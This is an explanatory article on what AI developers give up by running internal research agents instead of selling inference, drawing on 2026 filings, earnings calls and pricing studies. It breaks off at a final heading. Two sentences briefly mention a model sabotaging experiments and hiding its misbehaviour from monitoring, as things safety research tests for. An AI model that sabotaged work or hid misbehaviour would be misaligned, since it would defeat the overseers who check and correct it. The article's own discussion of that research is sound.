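# The opportunity cost of running internal AI researchers instead of selling inference

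## The choice between serving customers and running research agents

Companies that develop AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, run them on accelerators, which are chips suited to the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Examples include GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). A developer has a limited number of these chips at any moment, so it must choose whether to use each hour of chip time to answer paying customers, to run an AI agent that does research for the company, or to train and test a new model. This choice affects its income now and the models it will have later.

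Compute is the computing capacity of accelerators, measured in operations, chip-hours or dollars. Inference means running a trained model to produce output, such as a chatbot's reply or a block of code. Internal inference is inference whose output the developer uses for its own work. A research agent is an AI model that carries out a research task over many steps. It writes code, launches an experiment, analyses the results and decides what to try next.

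Research agents use compute for their experiments as well as for their own reasoning. When an agent trains a small model to test an idea, the chips that run the agent supply internal inference, while the chips that train the model supply experiment compute, which covers all the training and testing of models in research. An agent that mostly reads and plans needs very little experiment compute, but a training run on hundreds of chips may use far more compute than all the reasoning of the agent that started it.

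*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers record how they use compute. Its categories separate internal inference, such as running coding and research agents, from external deployment, which serves customers. They also include evaluation, experimentation and several stages of training.

### Marginal cost and opportunity cost

One way to measure the cost of an hour of internal use is its marginal cost, the extra money the developer pays for that hour. For a chip the developer already owns, this is mostly the cost of electricity, which is cheap compared with the chip.

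Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, models a typical American data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment and estimates its full annual cost at about $8.5 billion. The model assumes electricity at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, average use of 71% of capacity and a 14% overhead for cooling and other losses. Under those assumptions, electricity costs about $590 million a year, or 7% of the total. That share would be roughly 4.5% if the servers last three years and a little over 8% if they last seven. One megawatt of servers costs around $900 an hour to own, house and maintain, whether or not anyone uses them, and running them at full capacity adds about $95 an hour for electricity.

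Developers that rent their chips can be in much the same position. According to Herrera (2026), *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, Anthropic has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's compute between November 2026 and May 2033, however much it uses. Up to that minimum, Anthropic saves no money by leaving rented chips idle.

A developer with chips will run them. *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, an April 2026 article in the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues that the important decision is what to use the chips for, and that the relevant cost is opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use that the owner gives up.

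Some invented numbers show how far apart the two costs can be. Say an hour on an accelerator takes 10 cents of electricity, a customer would pay $4 for the output, and the developer expects an hour of a research agent's work to be worth $6. The electricity drops out, because the developer pays for it either way. Running the agent costs the $4 that the customer would have paid, and the developer comes out $2 ahead. If the agent's work were worth only $3, the developer would lose $1 on the hour, although a manager who looked only at the power bill would see a gain of $2.90. (Strictly, the sum forgone is the customer's payment less any other costs of serving that customer.)

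Running an internal agent forgoes revenue only if a customer would otherwise have bought the computing time. If demand falls overnight and chips would otherwise sit idle, running an agent until morning costs little more than the electricity. When customers want more than the developer can supply, each hour of chip time used internally displaces a sale. Stratechery expects the shortage to end at some point, in theory, once AI is good enough for enough uses and capacity has caught up, but says that point is further away than ever.

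Serving customers also has an opportunity cost. A developer that sells an hour of chip time to a customer forgoes whatever a research agent would have found in that hour, and this loss is much harder to estimate than the revenue forgone by running the agent. Neither loss appears in the company's accounts, which record what the developer paid for its chips and what it earned from them. Outsiders usually need someone inside the company to tell them what the chips would have earned in another use.

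### Microsoft's allocation in early 2026

Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, did say so, at least in part. Microsoft needs GPUs for its cloud business, Azure, which rents computing to other companies, including AI developers. It also needs them for the AI products it sells, chiefly the Copilot assistants, and for building its own models.

On a call on 28 January 2026, Hood told investors how Microsoft divides its GPUs (Microsoft, 2026). The company's own applications come first, to keep up with growing use of Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot. Research and product development come next, including GPUs for the AI specialists Microsoft had been hiring. Azure gets the remainder. Hood said that if she had given Azure all the GPUs that came online in the first two quarters of the fiscal year (July to December 2025), its growth figure "would have been over 40". Azure's reported year-on-year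 growth in the second of those quarters was 39%, or 38% after adjusting for exchange rates.

Microsoft (2026) reported on its July call that Azure's revenue grew 41% to more than $100 billion in the year to June 2026. That implies about $71 billion the year before, or nearly $18 billion in an average quarter, so each percentage point of growth is worth roughly $180 million a quarter. The difference between growth of "over 40" and 39 percent means Microsoft gave up at least that much Azure revenue, though Hood gave no upper limit.

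This can't be read as the cost of Microsoft's research, because Hood did not say how many of the diverted GPUs went to researchers and how many to Copilot. Copilot has paying customers, so Microsoft recovered some of the lost Azure revenue through Copilot sales. A single quarter also leaves out much of the cost. Hood described the allocation of GPUs as a long-term decision, but those that came online in December could have earned Azure only a few weeks' revenue before the quarter closed.

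Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, explained the choice by telling investors to count the margins of the Copilot products, and what they bring in over a customer's lifetime, alongside Azure's. He said that Microsoft did not want to maximise just one of its businesses. Stratechery reads him as saying that the company's own products have higher margins and lifetime value than Azure, but in the transcript he does not rank them. For research he offered no revenue comparison, only the remark that "compute is also R&D". He had defended the same policy on the previous quarter's call. CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings* quotes him as saying that Microsoft must fund its own research and models because they will set it apart in the long run, and that whenever it refuses outside business, he feels better the next day. He may well be right, but this is a judgement about the future, whereas Microsoft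 could have booked the revenue at once.

The 40% mark soon lost its significance. Azure grew 43% in the quarter to June 2026 and, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results, 48% in the quarter to September, but the shortage continued. In July Hood reported that engineers had got extra capacity from the existing chips and that Azure had "quickly monetized" it, a strong sign that Microsoft could have sold still more. In October she said that demand still exceeded supply, and Herrera describes the company as straining to balance its partners' needs against those of its own models.

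### What research agents change

Developers faced this trade-off before they had research agents, since training a model has always taken chips that could have served customers. But the largest training runs compete with customers mainly at the planning stage, because once a developer has set aside a block of chips for a run, it does not reconsider every hour whether a customer would pay more. Chan and colleagues note that pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a very large amount of data, takes months of planning and dedicated hardware reservations. Pre-training also favours particular sites, such as the Fairwater data centres, which Microsoft built with densely packed GPUs for large-scale training.

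A research agent competes much more directly, because it runs on inference, which is what customers buy. A bank engineer who asks a model to repair code and an internal agent that asks it to repair an experiment create nearly the same work for the hardware, and the same chips can often do both. In January, for example, Nadella said that Microsoft would use its own Maia 200 accelerator for inference and for generating training data for its internal superintelligence team, and also for inference for Copilot and for Foundry, the service through which Azure customers use AI models. Hood attributed part of that quarter's Azure growth to a "fungible fleet", whose chips can move between uses, which had let Microsoft shift some capacity to Azure and sell it within the quarter.

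Contracts limit this freedom, because a company can redirect only the computing capacity it has not already promised to customers. Hood also said that customers had already contracted for many of the GPUs Microsoft was buying, for most of the chips' useful life.

The number of agents matters at least as much as the hardware. A human research group grows only as fast as the company can hire, and its members need rest. Chan and colleagues point out that copies of an automated researcher could run in parallel, around the clock, for as long as there is compute to run them. Hiring therefore no longer limits internal demand for inference. A developer that wants a thousand more agents needs only the chips, and while chips are short it must take them from some other use. Customer demand is growing at the same time, and Stratechery attributes much of the surge to agents that call a model continuously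 with no person in the loop.

There may still be a limit to how many agents a developer should run. A thousand extra copies may come up with more ideas than the company has experiment compute to test, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such bottlenecks, along with the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work, could dampen the acceleration. The developer needs to know the marginal value of research agents, meaning the value that one more would add, and the average value of the agents it already runs can be a poor guide to that. If the first hundred do indispensable work while the next hundred mostly wait for experiments to finish, the average would still look excellent, even though the hours used by the second hundred would be better sold to customers.

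Chan and colleagues want companies to track how much inference they use internally compared with external deployment, because a shift towards internal use suggests that AI is taking over more of the research. A developer that is simply growing will use more of both. They add that the balance could also shift with market conditions or investor demands, so a rising internal share is some evidence of automation but doesn't measure it.

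### Customers, capability research and safety research

Chan and colleagues define AI research and development to include both capability research, which aims to make models more capable, and safety research, which aims to make them less likely to cause harm. A developer's compute therefore has three main uses: serving customers, capability research and safety research.

Both kinds of research use agents and experiments. One agent might look for a training method that improves a model's coding. Another might test whether the company's monitoring would catch a model sabotaging its experiments. Both agents could run on the same model and the same chips, so the hardware would be no reason to prefer one over the other.

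Customers, capability research and safety research all use the same compute, so what the developer gives up for an extra hour of safety research depends on which of the other two loses it. If the hour comes from customers, the developer loses revenue. If it comes from capability research, revenue doesn't change, but the next model arrives a little later or is a little weaker. Strictly, the opportunity cost is the more valuable of these two alternatives, but a company doesn't always take compute from the use it values least. The values are also hard to compare. Customers pay a price and capability researchers have test scores, but Chan and colleagues observe that safety is harder to measure, partly because a model might hide its misbehaviour.

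The three categories overlap in places. Training the next commercial model is mainly capability research, but training it to refuse dangerous requests is safety work. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can both reduce harm and improve the product. Chan and colleagues expect sorting compute into categories to be the main practical difficulty in tracking it, even though developers probably record their total use meticulously. They suggest software that labels each job on a computing cluster, with a second classifier for the logs of internal agents. Two companies could still define the categories differently and publish figures that aren't comparable.

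The safety share, the fraction of a developer's compute that goes to safety research, also means little unless the total is stated. If a developer devotes half of its compute to research and a tenth of that half to safety, it could truthfully report its safety share as 10% of research compute or 5% of all compute.

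## What the same compute would earn from customers

Company accounts give a first estimate of the revenue a developer forgoes when it runs a research agent. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an analysis of the company's amended IPO filing, Anthropic took in $16,956 million in the third quarter of 2026 and spent $9,863 million on compute and infrastructure. That is $1.72 of revenue for each dollar of compute, down from just over $2 the quarter before (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*).

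This ratio compares revenue with all of Anthropic's compute, although only part of that compute serves customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) uses Anthropic's filing to estimate that at least 73% of one leading developer's compute spending in 2026 is for purposes other than serving paying customers. If that share describes Anthropic's third quarter, the company earned the whole $17 billion from at most $2.7 billion of compute, or at least $6.37 for each dollar spent on serving. Anthropic would then seem to lose more than six dollars in sales for every dollar of compute it moves from customers to agents.

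That is almost certainly too high, because $6.37 is an average over all customers, and a developer that needs chips for its agents can take them from customers who bring in less. Free users pay nothing, so cutting their allowance loses no revenue this month. A subscriber on a flat fee usually pays the same after a small cut. A bank that pays by the token (a word or part of a word) stops paying as soon as it stops getting answers. The developer can also change its price when it has less to sell, which affects what it earns on the hours it still sells.

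Anthropic's growth suggests how far marginal revenue per dollar of compute can differ from the average. From the second quarter to the third, its revenue rose by $5,401 million and its compute expense by 77.4%, or about $4.3 billion. Each added dollar of compute came with about $1.26 of added revenue, compared with the average of $1.72. This is only a rough measure of marginal revenue, since some of the new compute went to research and some of it was unusually expensive. But using the average to predict the revenue from the added $4.3 billion of compute would have overestimated it by about $2 billion.

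The opportunity cost of a marginal hour of compute depends on what the developer does when it doesn't have enough. It can turn customers away, raise its price, or rent more chips.

### Rationing at a posted price

Suppose a developer charges a fixed price P for an hour of serving compute and has more willing buyers than chips. If it uses one of those hours to run its own agent, one buyer who would have paid P goes without. The other buyers still pay P, so the developer loses about P, as with the $4 customer in the earlier example.

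Developers seem to change their prices rarely. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) tracked prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which programmers send requests to hundreds of models. These include open models, which any company may download and host, and closed models, which only the developer and its partners can run. Weighted by usage, prices changed in 10.5% of weekly observations for open models and 0.9% for closed models. Most closed models never changed price, and Claude 4 Sonnet cost the same as its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When demand jumps and the price doesn't change, some customers have to wait or go without.

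Developers tend to charge the same amount per token however many tokens a customer buys. In the model in *How should AI be priced?*, a Toulouse School of Economics paper, this pricing maximises total value, which suggests that developers are putting adoption and growth ahead of short-term profit. A company with those priorities may well rather make customers wait than raise prices.

Anthropic openly rationed access to Claude in 2026. On 26 March, Thariq Shihipar, a member of its technical staff, announced tighter five-hour session limits for free users and subscribers at peak times. PCWorld's *Claude’s sudden surge in users is slowing it down for everyone* (2026) attributed this to servers that could not keep up with the surge. Shihipar expected about 7% of users to hit session limits they would not have hit before, according to The Letter Two's *Anthropic’s Demand Problem Is a Good Problem—Until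 It Isn’t* (2026). Weekly limits stayed the same. Hiner (2026) wrote that outages had taken Claude's uptime below 99% and that the new limits amounted to "surge pricing for chatbots". That description is about right for subscribers, who pay the same fee for less use at peak times.

Fortune (2026) reported in April that AI companies across the industry faced hard choices over which products to put first, because demand for agents was growing faster than infrastructure. It saw reasons to think Anthropic was shorter of compute than some rivals. One of those rivals agreed: in an internal memo, OpenAI's revenue chief called Anthropic's failure to secure enough compute a "strategic misstep". A competitor has every reason to say so, but the caps and outages point the same way. (Anthropic denied the further charge that it was degrading its models to cope with demand.)

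The shortage affected businesses as well as individual subscribers. *Datadog says AI failures stem mainly from capacity limits* (Tarre, 2026) describes usage data from thousands of companies that run language models in live products. About 5% of their requests failed, and capacity limits caused nearly 60% of those failures, so roughly 3% of all requests failed for lack of capacity. The problem continued into the autumn. In the latest survey of AI tools by the research firm Futurum, which its analyst Nick Patience wrote about on 19 November, rate limits, capacity caps or plan allowances had slowed or blocked work in the previous 30 days at 62% of the companies using Claude, 37% of those using ChatGPT and 32% of those using Gemini.

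These reports show that there was unmet demand, but not that an extra hour of compute would have sold for the full price. The Futurum figure counts companies that hit a limit at least once, however much time they lost. It also includes plan allowances, which a developer with spare chips might still set low to sell a bigger plan. The March caps applied to free users and subscribers. An extra hour for a subscriber who has run out of allowance brings in no direct revenue, and Anthropic gains only if that person renews or upgrades because of it. Some blocked work also gets done later. If a programmer hits a cap in the morning and finishes the job after lunch, the developer has postponed a sale or an obligation and lost very little.

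So P is the right cost when the agent displaces a customer who pays by the token and takes the work elsewhere. The immediate loss was smaller for most of the people the caps affected. The cost also depends on which customers the developer cuts off. In April, Anthropic released its Mythos model only to a group of large firms, citing the security risk from the model's skill at cyberattacks (Fortune, 2026). Stratechery pointed to a second motive. Those firms can and will pay a great deal, while a wider release, especially to subscribers who don't pay by usage, would have worsened a shortage that already affected the existing models. A developer that reserves scarce compute for its best customers gives up its least valuable sales first, so its agents cost it less than the average price.

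The cost can also exceed P, because a company that finds Claude blocked too often may move all its business to another developer. Anthropic would then lose far more than the price of the hour that prompted the move.

### Raising the price until demand fits

Suppose the developer sets its price so that customers want exactly as much compute as it can supply. When it uses an hour of compute for an internal agent, it raises the price slightly so that demand falls to match the remaining supply. It loses the sale of that hour but earns a little more on every hour it still sells.

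How much it recovers depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage by which the quantity sold falls when the price rises by 1%. Revenue is price times quantity, R = P × Q, so a small change in quantity changes revenue by

dR/dQ = P + Q × dP/dQ.

The first term is the price of the hour itself, and the second is the effect on all the other hours through the price. Since e = −(dQ/dP) × (P/Q), the second term equals −P/e, which gives

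dR/dQ = P(1 − 1/e).

Suppose a developer sells 100,000 hours at $4 each, with an elasticity of 1.1, and moves 100 of those hours, or 0.1%, to its agents. The price then rises by about 0.09%, roughly a third of a cent. The developer loses $400 on the hours it withdrew and gains about $364 on the rest, for a net loss of $36. That is 36 cents per withdrawn hour, or 9% of the price. An agent whose work is worth $3 an hour therefore leaves the company $2.64 better off for each hour it runs, whereas in the earlier example it lost the company $1 an hour by displacing a $4 sale.

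The result is very sensitive to e:

| Elasticity (e) | Revenue lost, as a share of the price | Cost of one hour at a price of $4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | $0.36 |
| 1.5 | 33% | $1.33 |
| 2 | 50% | $2.00 |
| 4 | 75% | $3.00 |
| 10 | 90% | $3.60 |

If customers can switch to a rival when the price rises slightly, e is very large and the developer loses nearly the whole price, as it does under rationing. At an elasticity of 1, it loses nothing. Below 1, the formula turns negative, so the developer would take in more money by selling less. A developer that cared only about revenue would then keep raising its price until customers became more sensitive to it.

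The figure of 1.1 comes from Demirer and colleagues, who studied open models that several companies host on OpenRouter at different prices. A model such as Llama is the same whoever hosts it, so comparing traffic between hosts helps isolate the effect of price. The researchers used 32,539 observations, each covering one host's traffic for one model on one day. They related the number of tokens to the price per token, controlling for the host's speed, the delay before its first token and the longest text it would accept.

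The paper's simplest estimate compares different models and gives a price elasticity of 0.55. That is too low because better models cost more and also sell more, which hides the effect of price. Comparing hosts of the same model raises the estimate to 1.08. The paper's preferred estimate, which also accounts for lasting differences between hosts and for each model's popularity on each day, is 1.11 with a standard error of 0.22.

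That standard error gives a 95% range of about 0.68 to 1.54. Putting those two values into the formula gives a revenue loss per hour of between minus 47% and plus 35% of the price. The data are therefore compatible with internal compute costing nothing, or costing a third of the posted price. Demirer and colleagues call their estimates preliminary, and they point out that OpenRouter's own software chooses a host for many requests, partly on price. Some of the measured sensitivity therefore comes from that software rather than from customers.

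The elasticity of 1.1 measured between hosts of open models may also be too high for a company like Anthropic, which sells closed models. Hosts of an open model compete with others selling the identical product, whereas nobody else makes Claude. Demirer and colleagues expect the elasticity for the whole market to be substantially smaller than the one between hosts, because a customer who leaves one host usually goes to another rather than giving up AI. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, describes demand as inelastic overall. It reports that companies with critical tasks keep paying for the best model, while hobbyists and routine software pipelines move to cheaper ones.

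Over a longer period the elasticity is probably higher. The estimate rests on day-to-day changes, and companies don't rebuild their software in response to a one-day price change. Demirer and colleagues note that firms take time to decide how much to use language models, and that usage has grown hugely as prices fell from year to year. They also found that the leading model on OpenRouter typically stayed on top for only a few months. A developer that raised its prices to free compute for agents might lose very little business in the first month but much more by the end of the year.

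Anthropic's accounts allow a rough check. If a dollar of serving compute earns $6.37 on average and customers all pay the same price, an elasticity of 1.1 implies that one more dollar of compute would earn only 58 cents. Buying more compute for customers would be profitable only if the elasticity were above about 1.2, or higher still if the new compute cost more than the old. Yet Anthropic bought compute at a premium in the third quarter. It may have wanted that compute for research, or to keep customers it would otherwise have lost for good. Another possibility is that the price wasn't clearing the market, which fits both the caps and the near-constant prices of closed models.

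The cost of internal research therefore depends heavily on whether the developer frees up compute by making customers queue or by raising its price. The same hour costs $4 if the developer turns away a paying customer and 36 cents if it raises its price to customers with an elasticity of 1.1. A developer that is already rationing and wants to run many more agents could reduce their cost by charging customers more, if it is willing to grow more slowly.

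### Renting replacement compute

A developer that can rent more chips can run the agent on the chips it already has and serve the customer on the rented ones, so it doesn't have to lose the customer for long. The agent then costs no more than the rent plus whatever the developer loses while it waits for the rented chips to arrive.

Suppose customers pay $4 an hour, and rented chips cost $2.50 an hour and take 60 days to arrive. An agent that needs one accelerator for a full year uses 8,760 hours. For the first 1,440 hours, before the rented chip arrives, the developer gives up $4 an hour from customers, or $5,760. For the remaining 7,320 hours it pays $18,300 in rent. The total is $24,060, or about $2.75 an hour, of which $2.50 is the rent and 25 cents is due to the delay. Without the option to rent, the year would have cost $35,040. Renting doesn't reduce the cost of an agent that runs for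 only two months, because the rented chip would arrive as the agent finished.

The cap matters only when renting compute costs less than giving up the sale. If the developer could raise its price and lose just 36 cents an hour, it would do that instead of renting.

Anthropic rented $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter, about half its compute bill, according to its amended filing as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors. The company says this compute "costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year contracts, but doesn't give the difference. It names the short-term compute as the main reason its adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%, and as one of two main reasons for its $567 million operating loss, along with $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations. Stratechery had predicted in April that Anthropic would become less cautious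 about buying compute and pay a high price for it.

These purchases are better evidence of what an hour was worth to Anthropic than average revenue or the OpenRouter elasticity. A company that pays a premium for extra compute presumably expects to get at least that much out of it. And if Anthropic could have rented a little less, each hour its agents used cost it an hour's rent at the short-term price. On this reasoning, a dollar's worth of ordinary long-term compute would have an opportunity cost somewhat above a dollar. It would be near $6.37 only if short-term chips cost about six times as much as long-term ones, and "significantly more" is an unlikely description of a gap that large.

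The reasoning assumes that Anthropic can adjust how much compute it rents. Cape Fear Advisors thinks it would most likely first drop two contracts with SpaceX, which will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either side can end them on 90 days' notice, but only after initial periods that run to January and March 2027. Until then, Anthropic saves nothing by needing less compute. It plans to replace its short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as that comes into service, which should lower the cost of internal use.

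Renting more compute can be as hard as renting less. dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Chip manufacturers can't quickly relieve the shortage. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, said in January that it would spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and that its customers still wanted more. While the total supply of chips is fixed, one developer usually rents chips that another would have used, so a buyer as large as Anthropic pushes up the price it pays.

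A Futurum survey of people who make decisions about data-centre chips points the other way. The share who named chip supply as their main constraint fell from 25.6% in the second half of 2025 to 12.4% in the first half of 2026, while the share who named budgets rose from 14.9% to 23.3%. Many buyers, then, can get chips if they have the money. But the survey covers a wide range of buyers, few of whom need billions of dollars' worth of compute, and it predates the quarter in which Anthropic rented so heavily. Futurum's November figures suggest that even $5.0 billion of extra compute did not end the rationing. Late in 2026, an hour of internal compute probably cost Anthropic somewhere between the short-term rent it paid when it could get more chips and the customer revenue it lost when it could not.

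### Off-peak hours

All these costs fall to little more than the price of electricity when no customer wants to buy the compute, so the total depends on how much of the week the compute would otherwise sit idle.

Shortly before it tightened its peak limits in March, Anthropic ran a promotion that doubled usage limits except from 5 am to 11 am Pacific time on weekdays. For a subscriber who used the full allowance, this halved the price of off-peak use. Shihipar advised people to move heavy background jobs to off-peak hours. Anthropic very likely had spare capacity in those hours, since it cut the price then and restricted use at peak times, but the promotion was temporary and Anthropic did not publish how busy its chips were.

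The busy window is 30 of the week's 168 hours, or 18%. If an hour costs $4 in that window and only 10 cents of electricity outside it, an agent that runs continuously costs about 80 cents an hour on average, while one that pauses every weekday morning costs 10 cents an hour. The 80 cents is only a rough estimate because it assumes that the hardware would otherwise sit idle in every off-peak hour, but it shows how much a developer can save by scheduling its agents around its customers.

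Customers can also use compute during the quiet hours. As more of them run agents overnight, demand becomes flatter and less compute sits idle. Chips that were idle on a night in March may well have had a paying user by November.

### Hardware that doesn't suit customers

A developer loses no customer revenue on a chip that customers couldn't have used. Gan compares two statements in Anthropic's filing that bear on how common such chips are. First, the company describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use, and says demand has historically exceeded capacity. On its own, this implies that almost any internal hour could have been sold to a customer. Second, the company warns that if its needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that suits them poorly. Gan gives the example of compute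 built for training, once the training is over.

Both can be true, because the first describes how Anthropic manages its current compute and the second describes what could happen to commitments that run for years. Companies selling shares also have a legal incentive to list everything that might go wrong. Gan treats the question as open and works through both extremes, one where all the compute freed from capability research can serve customers immediately and one where none of it can.

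When a chip built for training can serve customers, but produces less per hour than one built for serving, the forgone revenue falls in proportion to its output. If the training chip produces 60% as much, and the serving chip would earn $4 an hour, then using the training chip internally forgoes $2.40 an hour.

This discount applies more to experiments than to agents, because agents run on inference, and a chip that is bad at serving customers is usually bad at running agents too. The main exception is slow or unreliable hardware, since delays matter less for an agent working overnight than for a customer waiting at a keyboard. But Demirer and colleagues found that customers tolerate delays fairly well. In their preferred estimate, a 1% longer wait for the first token was associated with 0.13% less traffic, so a host that doubled its delay would lose only about 9% of its tokens. If customers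 are that tolerant, a slow chip keeps most of its value for serving them, and its owner can't treat it as free for internal use.

### Research budgets fixed in advance

Finally, an agent may cost little in customer revenue if companies schedule research for times when customer demand is low. Lennart Heim, who co-founded Epoch AI and used to lead compute research at a RAND centre on AI, has said that leading AI companies face continuing internal competition for compute, where more for research means less for customers. He wondered whether they ran experiments at night, when fewer people use ChatGPT.

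A reader's comment on ChinaTalk, a newsletter that published these remarks, disputes this. The commenter says each research team at a top developer gets a compute budget in advance and queues enough experiments to use nearly all of it, so research and serving do not compete for chips from hour to hour. If that is right, research leaves few idle hours, and a new agent takes its chips from another research job. The opportunity cost of the agent is then the result of the experiment it delays, not lost token sales.

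This is one person's account, and it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of a single pool. Still, a company that can move compute freely between uses may choose to do so only every few months. Hood's description of Microsoft's allocation as a long-term decision is consistent with this. Under such an arrangement, the manager who sets next quarter's research budget should compare the whole budget with what customers would pay for the same compute. During the quarter, a manager deciding whether to start another hundred agents should compare them with the experiments they would displace.

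## How developers divide compute between research and customers

Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on serving depends on how much of its compute goes to paying customers. Outsiders can use company accounts to put an upper limit on that share. Published estimates exist for OpenAI, but little information is available for Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI developer, formerly xAI) beyond their total computing capacity.

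### Anthropic

The main source for Anthropic is its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. In the six months to 30 June 2026, Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure and took in $16.286 billion of revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). At most 27% of that spending went to serving paying customers, compared with at most 38% in 2025.

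The 27% can be worked out from the gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers (the cost of revenue). Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, put Anthropic's margin at 85%. If that is the gross margin for the half-year, the cost of revenue was 15% of $16,286 million, or about $2,443 million. Even if Anthropic spent all of it on compute, it would be only 27.3% of the $8,945 million bill. In general,

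customer share of compute ≤ revenue × (1 − gross margin) ÷ compute expense.

This is an upper limit because cost of revenue usually also includes costs such as payment processing and customer support. If those made up a fifth of Anthropic's cost of revenue, paying customers would have used about 22% of its compute. Rounding also affects the limit, since a margin reported as 85% could be anything from 84.5% to 85.5%, which puts the limit between 26% and 28%.

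Epoch AI made a similar calculation for 2025 before the filing appeared, using figures reported by The Information. At a gross margin of 40%, Anthropic's projected revenue of $4.5 billion implied a cost of revenue of $2.7 billion, which Epoch AI treated as inference compute. Adding the $4.1 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on training gives a total of $6.8 billion, of which inference made up 40%. That share is close to the 38% limit from the filing, and the projected revenue was close to the final figure of $4,585 million given in Sacra's *Anthropic*. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative because they rely on second-hand accounts.

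The rest of the bill for the first half of 2026, at least 73% of the total or $6.5 billion, paid for training new models, the experiments behind them, Anthropic's own use of Claude (including its research agents), and free users, who bring in no revenue. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) treats most of the bill as research and development. That is very likely right, but it doesn't follow from the 27% limit alone. Research, development and internal use could have taken less than half of the bill only if free users had used more than $2.0 billion of compute in six months, nearly as much as the limit for all paying customers. That would be surprising for a company that Sacra describes as focused on enterprise customers.

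Anthropic's annual rate of spending on compute for customers rose even as their share of the total fell. It spent up to $2.4 billion on serving them in the first half of 2026, compared with up to $2.7 billion in all of 2025, so the annual rate rose by about 80%. Spending on everything else more than tripled, from $4.1 billion a year to an annual rate of $13 billion.

Each dollar spent on serving customers also brought in far more revenue. At a gross margin of 40%, a dollar of cost brings in $1.67, and at 85% it brings in $6.67. Better chips, more efficient models, fuller use of the hardware and customers who pay more could all contribute to such a rise, and we can't tell from the margin how much each contributed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's compute bill fell from $2.51 per dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. That figure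 covers research as well as serving, so it can fall simply because revenue grows faster than the research budget.

The share of Anthropic's compute going to paying customers probably fell, although the drop in the upper limit does not prove it. The share could have stayed at 27% throughout only if compute made up no more than about 71% of Anthropic's cost of revenue in 2025 and all of it in early 2026. Such a large change in the mix of costs within a year seems unlikely.

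### OpenAI

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and development, including training, and about half for inference for its users. In 2024, research and development made up about three quarters of its compute spending.

OpenAI's spending on research compute rose substantially even as research's share of the total fell. Its total compute spending has been growing about threefold a year, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If OpenAI spent 100 units on compute in 2024, about 75 went to research and development and 25 to inference. In 2025 it spent about 300 units, split evenly between the two. Spending on research compute therefore roughly doubled, while spending on inference grew about sixfold.

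In earlier work, Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than to the final training runs that produced its released models. Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other developers.

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified, show its costs but little about how it used its compute. According to the summary in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had costs of $34 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion and paid close to half of those costs to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. About 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft, so Microsoft's chips were certainly serving customers. But Microsoft can also supply compute for research, and the payments don't show how the chips were divided between the two uses.

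### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

Epoch AI also estimates how much compute three other developers used in December 2025, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a widely used GPU. The median estimates are 1.58 million for Google DeepMind (90% range 1.0 to 2.5 million), about 1.0 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs (0.6 to 1.6 million), and 615,000 for SpaceXAI, which has a much narrower range. Each estimate covers research, training and inference together, without a breakdown.

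Google and Meta are especially hard to assess because their AI laboratories share chips with much larger businesses. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Google's holdings at the equivalent of about five million H100s. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies and also runs Google's Gemini model for business customers. Google DeepMind shares the other half with content recommendation and other systems. The split between cloud and internal use therefore doesn't show how much compute Gemini uses.

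By third-party estimates, Meta split its compute about evenly in mid-2025 between frontier AI and recommendation systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see on Instagram. It shifted sharply towards frontier AI later that year. If Meta takes chips from recommendation systems for a research agent, it loses some advertising revenue, whereas Anthropic would lose sales of Claude.

SpaceXAI can also rent its chips to a competitor. In 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone has about half the capacity that SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates the rent at up to $15 billion a year. SpaceXAI was also planning to expand Colossus 2 to around 1.4 million H100-equivalents, so it could still have at least as much compute for its own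 research as it had before the deal.

### Comparing the percentages

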